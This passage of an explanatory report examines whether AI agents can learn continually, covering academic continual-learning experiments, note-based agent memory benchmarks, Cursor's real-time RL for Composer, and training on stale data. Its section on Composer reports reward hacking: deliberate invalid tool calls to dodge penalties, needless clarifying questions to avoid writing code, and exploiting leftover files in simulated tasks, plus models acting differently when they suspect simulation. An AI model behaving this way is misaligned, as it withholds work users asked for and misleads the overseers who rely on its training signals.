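Most papers test a new method on tasks that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July paper led by researchers at UC Berkeley, instead put eight methods through the same sequences, all but one of them with the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B. After each stage of training, the researchers tested the model on every stage, past and future. If R(i, j) is the score on stage j after training on stage i, and there are K stages, the average change on earlier stages is

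[1/(K − 1)] Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)],

summed over every stage k before the last. A model that scored 60% on tool use right after learning it and 55% at the end would contribute −5 points. The researchers also measured whether early stages helped with later ones that the model had not yet trained on.

Two of the methods rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. Four updated all the weights: supervised fine-tuning, self-distillation with the previous stage's model as the teacher, online RL, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour its better answers over its worse ones. The other two were Cartridges, which compresses study material into a block of stored memory, and a form of test-time training. Each stage had about 500 examples, so the methods that updated all the weights trained for only about 16 steps per stage.

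In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. Self-distillation was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting points. One of the instruction-writing methods improved its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

The second test measured a different skill, replacing outdated facts. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on the changes in three stages. Online RL gained 1.6 points on average and 6.2 in its best stage, more than any other method that updated weights. Self-distillation seemed to damage the model, whose score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect.

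That damage disappeared when the researchers corrected the test. Many of the Wikipedia edits had only changed formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. In the corrected version, self-distillation preserved the model's knowledge of unchanged facts but failed to teach it the new ones. Online RL reached about 0.22 on the final set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and preference training did equally well. The finding that online RL adapts best to new knowledge is therefore weaker than it sounds. Each stage has 50 test facts, so an improvement of 0.05 amounts to two or three more correct answers. The paper also lists the test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If they don't overlap, training could hardly have taught the model the answers, and one would expect small gains from any method.

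The third test had six stages, one for each year from 2015 to 2020. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Online RL got worse on both past and future years. When a share price rises for reasons unrelated to the report, RL reinforces bad reasoning that happened to predict the rise. Self-distillation stayed at about 50% accuracy on past years and reached about 62% on future ones. But near the end, only one future year of 50 reports remained, so 62% is about 31 correct predictions, compared with 25 from guessing. Test-time training averaged 46.9% and never did better than the untrained model.

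The weight updates were also sensitive to step size. In the first and third tests, supervised fine-tuning needed a tenth of the step size used for self-distillation, because larger steps made the model collapse within about one stage. A developer running daily updates would have to find safe settings for material that changes every day.

### Learning from a stream of conversations

The sequences in the Berkeley experiments came from fixed datasets. In CLaaS, a trial by Fallah and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight model learned to resist attempts to make it break its rules. This trial is closer to real use because the training data came from conversations as they happened. Standard online RL is hard to apply to such conversations because it needs several attempts at the same task, and a deployed agent can't repeat the same conversation with a customer.

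CLaaS stores each conversation with its score and uses it for several updates. One GPU runs the model while another trains a LoRA adapter, which the system swaps in without stopping the service. Fallah and colleagues divided the 100 conversations into five blocks of 20, saved a checkpoint after each block, and averaged the results over nine runs. Self-distillation, which can also learn from written feedback, raised the success rate from 27% to 75%. Two conventional RL methods reached 44% and 49%. Putting examples from earlier conversations in the prompt, without training, gave 24%, slightly below the 27% baseline. On blocks it had not yet trained on, the self-distilled model averaged 61%, so it had learned something more general than the right replies to particular attacks.

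Reusing old conversations has a limit. As the weights change, a stored reply becomes less typical of what the model would say now. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each reply's influence by

ρ = (probability of the reply now) / (probability when the model gave it),

with a cap on how far the result can move the weights. If a reply's probability has fallen from 50% to 10%, ρ is 0.2. With one of the conventional RL methods, results improved as Fallah and colleagues let each conversation stay in use for up to 25 updates, but at 50 training collapsed. Self-distillation still worked at 50. Replaying a model's own attempts is therefore harder than replaying ordinary text, which stays valid however much the model changes. Mixing in some old successes can still help, as it did in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but a frontier developer could make more than 50 updates in a single night.

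### What a developer can do that the experiments rule out

Academic research on continual learning usually assumes that a model's earlier training data are missing or scarce. Hou and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of the classical problem. The assumption fits a robot with little storage, or a university team working with a model whose training data are secret, but not OpenBrain, which would have Agent-2's pretraining text, its practice tasks with their automatic tests, and every earlier checkpoint.

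Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI included real old data, in this case pretraining text, in the RL stage for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to limit the loss of other abilities. OpenBrain could avoid outdated attempts in RL by keeping the old tasks and having the current model try them again.

It could also retrain from an earlier checkpoint. Instead of building on the previous day's weights, as in *AI 2027*, a developer could start every day from the same saved weights, W₀, and train on everything collected so far:

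Wₙ₊₁ = Train(W₀, D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ).

The agent would still get new weights every day that reflect the previous day's work. But damage to the weights would no longer build up, because each day's training would start from an undamaged copy. If Tuesday's data turned out to be harmful, the developer could delete them and train again. Frequent restarts would also make the network less likely to lose plasticity. However, bad habits could still spread through the data.

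The drawback of retraining from W₀ on all the data so far is that it takes much more compute. If training on one day's data takes one unit of compute, 60 ordinary daily updates take 60 units, while retraining on everything each day takes 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830. The developer could instead make ordinary updates on most days and retrain from W₀ once a week, which would take about 310 units over the same period. Keeping only the most useful data could reduce this further.

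Retraining is harder for RL, because the restarted model would have to learn from attempts that a later version made. One solution is to train it to imitate the later version's best attempts. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this caused no more forgetting than RL itself.

### What "unsolved" means

A complete solution to continual learning would let a model go through hundreds of updates while keeping its old abilities, replacing outdated facts without disturbing others, and learning the last batch as easily as the first. The cost of each update would also have to stay roughly constant as the model's history grew. Retraining from an old checkpoint could meet every condition except constant cost. For a company that has kept its data, the remaining problem is mostly that the reliable method is expensive and gets more so over time.

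Nobody has shown that methods that see only the new material work for long enough to support two months of daily updates. The share-price test had six stages, and the sleep framework's translation test had two. The models whose weights were updated in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights. OpenBrain could still run daily updates for two months by paying for replay and regular retraining, even if continual learning from new material alone remained unsolved.

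## Can agents learn from experience without changing their weights?

An agent with frozen weights can still learn if it can reread a record of what happened before. Its developer then avoids the cost of retraining and the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

The simplest method is to use a long context window. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, about a million tokens for several current models. The software around the model can put full records of earlier attempts in front of each new task, and the model picks up facts and procedures from them, which researchers call in-context learning. The records eventually fill the window, and the software then has to drop some or have the model replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction.

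External memory gets around the size limit because the agent retrieves only the few notes that seem relevant. But the agent has to write useful notes, find them at the right moment and revise them when they prove wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a growing collection can return irrelevant notes, accumulate bad ones and mislead the agent when the tasks change.

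In *AI 2027*, each day's experience Dₙ changes the weights. Here the weights W stay the same and the notes M change instead:

Mₙ₊₁ = Revise(W, Mₙ, Dₙ).

W is in the formula because the model usually writes its own notes. A better model may therefore learn more from the same experience.

### One cycle of note-taking

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. The agent played a bank's customer-service worker, and another model played the customer. The agent could search about 700 documents containing the bank's rules. It passed a task if it left the bank's database in the correct state. The agent went through the whole set of 97 tasks four times, starting with no notes.

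During a conversation, the agent could search its notes but not add to them, so it could not record a confident mistake as a fact. Afterwards it learned whether it had passed. In one version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a rule in the form "when this situation arises, then take this action". The software rejected rules that left out crucial details, such as the name of a credit card. If the agent had failed and received no correction, it could write only what to avoid. It also rated the notes it had retrieved, and these ratings affected how prominently the notes appeared in later searches.

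With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 0.248 to 0.397. The higher figure averages all four rounds, including the first, when the model had few or no notes. Sonnet passed 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Without notes, its results stayed flat. The rate for Mistral Large, a weaker model, rose from 0.064 to 0.170 with corrections, but only to 0.103 when the feedback was just whether it had passed.

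Most of this improvement came from repeating the same tasks. The customer's replies varied, so the agent still had to recognise the situation, but a correction gave it the answer to a task that was certain to return. By the end of the first round, it had notes from almost every other task, yet its first-round success rate was about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. A research agent would rarely repeat exactly the same experiment, so it would need lessons that carry over to new ones.

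### Do agents improve with practice?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests whether agents learn from experience using *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game. Agents get the rulebook and can take notes between games. They can achieve up to 21 objectives, which they must discover themselves. The first results, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed no improvement by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's score of 20.

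The agents rarely experimented with different sets of cards, although the choice of cards could double the achievable score. They also handled fatigue badly. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the game's day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost about 2.1 cards to fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. An outside audit later found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

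A high score does not prove that an agent learned, because it may have played well from the start. Epoch AI therefore began comparing two kinds of run:

learning gain = (best of the last two scores in a ten-game run) − (best score in a two-game run).

In July, the gains from experience were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's author page, *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch AI then banned the card.

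The newest results overturn the finding from July. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The comparison with humans is less exact than the title suggests. Epoch AI measures people's gains from their first two games to their last two, and the human players knew that the first games did not count, which could make their gains look larger. However, Epoch AI did not see anyone taking the early games less seriously.

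*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses a similar comparison on sequences of related tasks, measuring how much better a model does with its accumulated history than when it starts fresh each time. For example, an agent that works out how a database is organised should need fewer queries to answer later questions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Some agents kept the full history in context, some maintained a notepad, and some used Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. Replaying the raw history could beat dedicated memory systems, but it can be expensive because the model has to process the history again for each task. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists spending alongside performance.

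*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to professional work. It has 120 "ladders" of five assignments each, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. In one ladder, the agent reviews updates to a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to an older version, checks its security, and writes up the known faults for customers. Agents keep their notes across all 120 ladders. After a failed submission, they get a hint about what went wrong and one more try.

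The CLE Team, which built the exam, tested 11 models in 17 combinations of model and software. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of the assignments and 23.3% of the ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each completed 33.2% of the assignments. With a single submission and no hint, Opus 5 completed 42.2%. The team did not test any models from the newer GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series.

The low scores on full ladders do not show whether agents learn. An agent that learned nothing and passed 75% of the assignments it reached would finish 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the ladders and complete about 46% of all assignments, which is almost exactly how Opus 5 did. But Opus 5 could have learned and still scored this way, because later assignments have longer checklists and could be harder. To find out, the CLE Team would need to repeat the exam with the agent's notes erased before each ladder.

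The software also affects the results. Six models averaged 28.2% in a program called Hermes-Agent but 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models across several memory systems and found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. A poor result may therefore come from how the model and its notes work together.

### Notes compared with weight updates

These tests all use frozen weights, so they cannot show whether training would have worked better. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compares learning with and without weight changes in Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The model did 109 tasks in four environments: repairing a Python library, operating file-management apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing database queries. It did the tasks within each environment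 in sequence, in five different orders. It made 16 scored attempts at each new task, then learned from these and from further unscored attempts before moving on. A higher score therefore meant that earlier tasks had helped with later ones.

Some versions of the agent saw full records of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. Others trained a LoRA adapter through RL or self-distillation, and some did both. The table gives average success rates in percent. The versions with records use the selection rule that worked best without training, which keeps one successful attempt per task until the space is full.

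| | Frozen weights | RL | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts in context | 28.8 | 37.0 | 27.1 |
| Earlier attempts in context | 49.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

Most of the improvement came from context alone. Adding RL to the best context method gained only 2.2 percentage points and did not help in every run. RL helped more when the records also included failed attempts, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8%. On the database tasks, the longest sequence, RL alone scored 33.1%, slightly more than the best context method's 32.7%.

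The two methods also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With earlier attempts in context, it spent less time looking up how the apps worked or searching the Python library, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries. Adding RL largely restored the test queries, while the agent still spent less time looking up familiar information. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that RL can correct shortcuts the agent takes when it has earlier attempts in context, but they did not show that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

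Fallah and colleagues found almost the opposite in their trial of resistance to manipulation, where examples in the prompt did not help but self-distillation nearly tripled the success rate. The results may differ because the agents had to learn different things. Records work well for learning where a file is or how an app works, while holding firm against a manipulative user is more of a habit. However, the experiments also used different models and training recipes, so this explanation is uncertain.

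### What notes can carry

Notes work well for facts and procedures that someone can write down. An agent can use them immediately, without waiting for a training run, and they can outlast the model that wrote them. In the banking experiment, Mistral Large scored 0.289 with Sonnet 5's finished notes, compared with 0.24 (23 of 97 tasks) in the last round with its own. Mistral's notes also raised Sonnet's score from 0.248 to 0.314. But both models were tested on the same 97 tasks that the notes described.

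Using notes from one kind of work on another is riskier. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave agents records from another environment, they did better at repairing the Python library but worse at using the apps.

A long context also has limited room. In the Python environment, 76,000 tokens held records from about six of the 21 earlier tasks. At that rate, a million tokens would hold records from about 80 tasks, far fewer than three datacenters full of research agents would complete in a day. External memory could store all the records, but the agent would still have to find the right ones and fit them into its context.

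Skills that depend on many small judgements seem harder to write down. In Epoch AI's first tests, agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when given a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the first guide's limited effect was partly due to shortcomings in its advice.

Training can give the model abilities that remain when its records are removed. Mirtaheri and colleagues retested an agent that had learned through both context and RL. On the Python tasks, it scored 43.8% with both the records and the new weights, 32.1% with only the new weights, and 23.6% with only the records. On the app tasks, however, the agent kept most of its performance with only the records, and did worse than the original model with only the new weights. There was only one run per environment, and the agent had already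 seen the tasks, so the results may partly reflect memorised answers.

Weight changes may help most clearly by making a model better at using notes. Epoch AI observed that more capable models wrote better notes and gained more from practice. The models that now improve at *Earthborne Rangers* do so with frozen weights, after their developers trained and released them in the ordinary way. An agent can therefore get better at learning from experience with each new release, even if its weights never change between releases.

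## Has any widely used agent been trained this way already?

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has done something close to it with its coding agent, Composer. In March 2026 the company announced that it was training Composer on users' reactions and replacing the weights as often as every five hours. This is the frequent-checkpoint arrangement, with real users' sessions as the training data. Unlike Agent-2, Composer writes software for customers rather than doing AI research, but Cursor has given the most detailed public account of a training loop like Agent-2's.

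### Cursor started with autocomplete

Cursor first used the method in 2025 on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people want.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

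0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows nothing when the chance is lower.

To turn these rewards into an update, let π(a|s) be the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) the reward. The average reward J rises fastest in the direction

∇J = average of R(s, a) ∇ ln π(a|s).

The formula holds only if the average is over actions chosen by the model being updated, so the data should be on-policy. CLaaS compensated for outdated data by reweighting it, whereas Cursor collected new data after every update. Deploying a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours.

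The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. That is useful in an editor, but much narrower than learning to write better code.

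### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer handles larger jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Most of its RL takes place in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person supervising the work. A model can also sometimes tell that it is in a simulation and try tricks there that it would not use with customers, as Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, described in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded a few weeks after the model launched in March 2026. Training on real sessions, which Cursor calls real-time RL, avoids both problems.

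Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns their reactions into rewards, which the training algorithm uses to update all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint for significant losses of ability, including on its own programming benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and collects data from its use for the next cycle.

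The whole process takes about five hours, which is fast enough for all or almost all of the data to come from the checkpoint being updated. If it were slower, Cursor would have to either update rarely or train on data from outdated weights. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Even fresh data is noisy, so each update needs a lot of it. Suppose half of all sessions satisfy the user, and a change to the model would raise this to 51%. To measure the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point, Cursor would need about 20,000 sessions with each version. Simulated training gets more information from each task because the model can attempt it 16 or 128 times. A customer's request normally gets one attempt, and a failure may just mean the request was hard.

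Cassano therefore called real-time RL "pretty inefficient". Each update has to be large, and many GPUs sit idle while Cursor waits for new data. The method also cannot produce a good agent from scratch, because people will not use a bad one long enough to generate the data it needs. So Composer first learns to reason and use tools in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor build its training infrastructure, described the live stage as a cherry on top.

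Cursor's infrastructure is a good sign for anyone who wants to build Agent-2. For Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor used four clusters of GPUs in distant parts of the world. One cluster did all the training, while copies of the model attempted tasks on the other three. Training produced a new set of weights, about a terabyte, every 5 to 15 minutes. Each update left many weights unchanged, so Cursor sent only the changes, which were perhaps a twentieth of the full size. They usually arrived in under a minute, and the copies paused for about 30 seconds to load them. Cursor uses the same technology to distribute the weights from real-time RL. OpenBrain divides work between datacenters in a similar way, except that it trains at two sites. Sending out new weights once a day should be relatively easy.

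### How much did Composer improve?

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The tests covered users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

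All three changes are improvements, and they were measured in real work rather than on a benchmark. But the first two are small. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before and the 2.28% is a relative increase, about 82% would stay now. The biggest change is in speed, which people appreciate, but it is not evidence that the agent can solve harder problems.

Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how many updates separated the versions. They also don't describe the full reward, which Cassano declined to discuss. Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes, so the tests may partly measure what Cursor was training the model to do. The numbers are still decent evidence that the loop made a commercial product slightly better, but they can't show whether the gains would have kept growing over hundreds of updates or levelled off after ten.

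### How Composer gamed its rewards

Reward hacking means getting a high training score in a way the developer did not intend. Jackson and colleagues report two examples from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward.

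Suppose success is worth 1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded from training and so is never penalised. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, and some of their probability can shift to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call would then score −1, making an honest attempt the better choice again.

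The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but Composer's reward never made another question worse than a risky edit. The share of responses containing edits fell, and it would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. The simplified reward for Tab deliberately gives a zero for doing nothing, since making no suggestion is often the best an autocomplete model can do, but a similar zero let Composer avoid writing the code that people had asked for.

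Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but is also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is plausible for blatant cheating, but they credit monitoring rather than complaints with catching the needless questions, and by then customers had already been working with the affected model. Both fixes also needed people to work out what the model was doing and rewrite part of the training system, so a loop that ran unattended would have kept reinforcing the same behaviour every five hours.

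Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulated tasks, where no customer is involved. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a Java program. Cursor found both tricks using AI monitoring tools.

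### Is the loop still running?

Cursor was training Composer this way in spring 2026. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company was shipping a new version "every few hours" and trying to shorten the interval while it worked out the right training settings. He expected to lengthen the interval again as Composer took on longer tasks.

Cursor has said little about real-time RL since. Its May announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention it, and attributes the improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), a mid-year talk by a Cursor engineer, describes a slower process in which users rate responses, A/B tests compare checkpoints, and the company uses the results to prepare tests and tasks for the next round of training. Cursor could be doing this alongside real-time RL, so neither source shows that real-time RL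 has stopped. But there is no public confirmation that it continues, and no public count of the updates any version of Composer has received.

Cursor also didn't keep training one set of weights. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than from the weights that live training had produced for Composer 1.5. Two months later, Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. At one update every five hours, Cursor could have made about 290 updates to Composer 2 in those two months if it never paused. Composer 2.5 could still have benefited from those updates through data or changes to the training method, but it did not inherit the updated weights.

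This resembles the safer version of Agent-2, in which the developer regularly retrains from an old checkpoint. Cursor probably had a different reason, since it also wanted to change the earlier stages of training. Even so, the retraining means that no public version of Composer has been through a year of accumulated updates.

### What about forgetting?

Composer 2 is far larger than the models in the academic experiments. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, has a trillion weights, about 30 billion of which are active for each token. Cassano's remarks imply that Cursor applied the live loop to Composer 2. If so, a model of roughly frontier size can be updated frequently without immediately collapsing. Cursor has not disclosed the size of Composer 1.5, the model with published gains.

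The Cursor example is much weaker evidence about long-run forgetting. Cursor hasn't published test scores comparing early and late checkpoints from the live loop. Its checks before deployment should catch a sudden loss of programming ability, but could miss small losses that build up over many updates.

Forgetting also matters less to Cursor than to a general-purpose developer. Cassano said that the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor, and wants to free the model's limited capacity from "distractions". Cursor might therefore be pleased if Composer forgot most of its French. A research agent needs a broader range of abilities, including some it may not use for months, so it could not forget as much and still do its job.

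Another limit is that Moonshot had already done the expensive pretraining. Its statement congratulating Cursor, quoted in Willison (2026), describes Kimi K2.5 as the foundation for Composer 2. Cursor then did a large amount of further training before releasing the model to users, so its live loop shows what can be done with an existing capable model. A frontier developer would have such a model too, so this limit matters less for Agent-2 than the difference in the kind of work. Most of Composer's interactions are short enough for the user to react within an hour of a suggested edit, much sooner than many research results arrive.

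### Do frontier developers do the same?

There is no first-hand public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI deploys successive checkpoints from one RL run as Cursor did. A social media exchange in July 2026 suggested that frontier developers might, but no firmer evidence has followed. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgements and release a new named model every few months. They were describing their competitors from outside, so this is weak evidence of what those companies do internally.

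Grok 4.5, a 1.5-trillion-weight model from Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI), comes closest to being an exception. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported on June 28 that employees of Musk's companies were using the model while RL continued to improve it. The public launch followed on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so employees may have used a model that was still being trained for about ten days. But Musk did not say that the testers received new weights or that their sessions were used in training, so this may have been ordinary testing of an early copy.

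Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* states that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. However, the companies used those interactions to train a later, separately named model, not to update the weights of the agent that had taken part in them.

The next version came five weeks later. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that the company used Grok 4.5 to produce new example solutions in science, software engineering and office work, filtered out the bad ones with model-based checks, and trained Grok 4.6 on the rest. This partly resembles OpenBrain's loop, since one model's filtered output helps train the next, but the step took weeks and ended in a separate release. In November, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) again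 described the usual order of pretraining, then RL, then a limited release.

A developer can also have good reasons to collect feedback without updating a live model. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding agent built by the companies Cognition and Applied Compute. Employees who tried an early version complained that it reported bugs it could have ruled out by looking up how the program defined a variable. The developers realised that it lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions, so they built them and retrained the model. Rewards from users might have trained the old version to report fewer bugs, but could not have given it the missing tools.

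SpaceX, which owns Cursor, is the company best placed to copy Cursor's method. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed the acquisition, giving Cursor access to what it calls the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Cassano had said in the spring that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs while the big labs had millions, so it should now be easier for Cursor to leave hardware idle during live training. SpaceXAI therefore has a frontier model, a widely used coding product and colleagues who have run the loop, but it has not announced that it will train Grok this way.

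## What changes when the agent does research instead of short coding tasks?

Cursor could update Composer every five hours because most Composer tasks end, and users react to the results, well within that time. An AI experiment can run for days, and it may take weeks more to find out whether the result was good. A research agent updated daily would therefore have to learn from work it began under older weights.

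### One day with 10,000 copies

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a research agent around the clock. Every task takes five days, and the copies start on different days, so about 2,000 tasks finish each day. If the developer updates the weights every night, each task spans about five versions of the model.

During the day, the copies write code and run experiments, which need their own hardware and can keep a copy waiting for hours. In the evening, software scores the 2,000 finished tasks. It can measure how fast a program runs, but not whether an idea would improve the developer's next large model. Overnight, the training algorithm updates the weights, using decisions made by five different versions of the agent. The developer then has to test the new version, but testing whether it can still do five days of research takes five days. By the time such a test reveals a problem, the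 weights have changed five more times. In the morning, the developer has to replace the old version with the new one while 8,000 copies are in the middle of a task.

The scores from ordinary work could partly make up for the missing test. If half the tasks succeed, 2,000 results give the success rate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points from one day to the next would be noticeable. But because several versions worked on each task, developers could not tell from the drop which update caused it.

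The 8,000 busy copies could keep their old weights until they finish. A task that began on Monday under version 1 would then end on Friday, when the newest version is number 5, and all its data would be four updates old. The copies could instead switch every night and carry on from their notes and the text so far. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure the age of such mixed data as

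lag = (1/T) Σ (j − vₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the attempt, j is the current version and vₜ is the version that produced token t. If the agent writes equally much each day, the average lag is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5 = 2. Switching halves the lag, but each version has to continue a plan that an earlier one made.

### Learning from out-of-date work

Developers already deal with a milder form of this problem. In the simplest kind of RL, every copy finishes its attempts before the weights change, so one slow attempt can leave thousands of GPUs idle. Asynchronous RL lets the copies keep working while training goes on. The hardware stays busy, but the training data come from slightly older weights, so they are no longer fully on-policy.

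*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) updates the weights while the model is still writing an answer. The GPUs that generate text pause briefly, load the new weights and continue from the last token. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight model reached the same scores about twice as fast as with conventional RL. To correct for old data, the algorithm reweights each token by its probability ratio, as CLaaS does, and caps the ratio at 5. Text generated by a mix of old and new weights also stayed close to what the newest weights would have produced on their own.

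Developers have since used the technique to train released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating weights during generation made its RL system up to four times faster without hurting accuracy. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a stricter system, which discards any attempt more than one optimizer step old. An optimizer step is one adjustment of the weights, based on one batch of data.

How much lag training can tolerate depends on the algorithm. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics, allowing older data slowed early learning, most clearly when the data could be up to eight steps old. Some of the lag came from finished attempts waiting in a queue. Discarding the surplus let asynchronous RL match synchronous RL with 47.1% less GPU time. They didn't simply discard the oldest attempts, because hard problems take longest and the model would have ended up practising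 mostly on easy ones.

Conventional RL broke down in Piché and colleagues' experiments when they took 64 steps on one collection of attempts. A year later, *COPC* (2026) reported gains that persisted at a lag of 64 steps, with training 1.7 times as fast as with the synchronous version of the same algorithm. The method corrects both the weight given to each old attempt and the estimate of how much better than expected that attempt was.

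These lags are measured in optimizer steps, and a nightly update may contain many of them. *AceGRPO* (2026) used batches of 64 attempts to train an agent on machine-learning competitions. At that batch size, 2,000 finished tasks would provide about 31 steps a night, and Monday's work would be 125 steps old by Friday. With the batches of 1,024 used in *PipelineRL*, there would be about two steps a night, and Monday's work would be eight steps old by Friday. A developer could therefore stay within the range that researchers have tested by using large batches, but the model would get very few steps per day. Motif 3's one-step limit would exclude every task in the example.

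Long tasks also make the correction less exact. If an update makes each token in a 10,000-token record just 0.1% more likely, the whole record becomes about 22,000 times as likely (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and a few such records could dominate the update. Correcting each token separately and capping the ratios prevents this, but it ignores how earlier decisions change the situations the agent faces later. *BRACE* (2026) limits the correction to a fixed number of tokens after each decision. It did best on 13 of 16 measures across four kinds of long task.

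Popular RL methods also need a group of attempts at the same task. In groups of 16, the 2,000 finished attempts would cover only 125 different tasks. *BRACE* points out that the slowest attempt in a group sets the lag for all of them, so 15 results might wait days for the last. Repeating real research 16 times would also waste a lot of hardware. The alternative is to train a second model to predict the expected score, so that a single attempt is enough. *Li²SAO* (2026) works on this kind of training. Its system also records each token's probability as the model produces it, so the algorithm can correct for weight changes even if several happen during one task.

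### One score for five days of work

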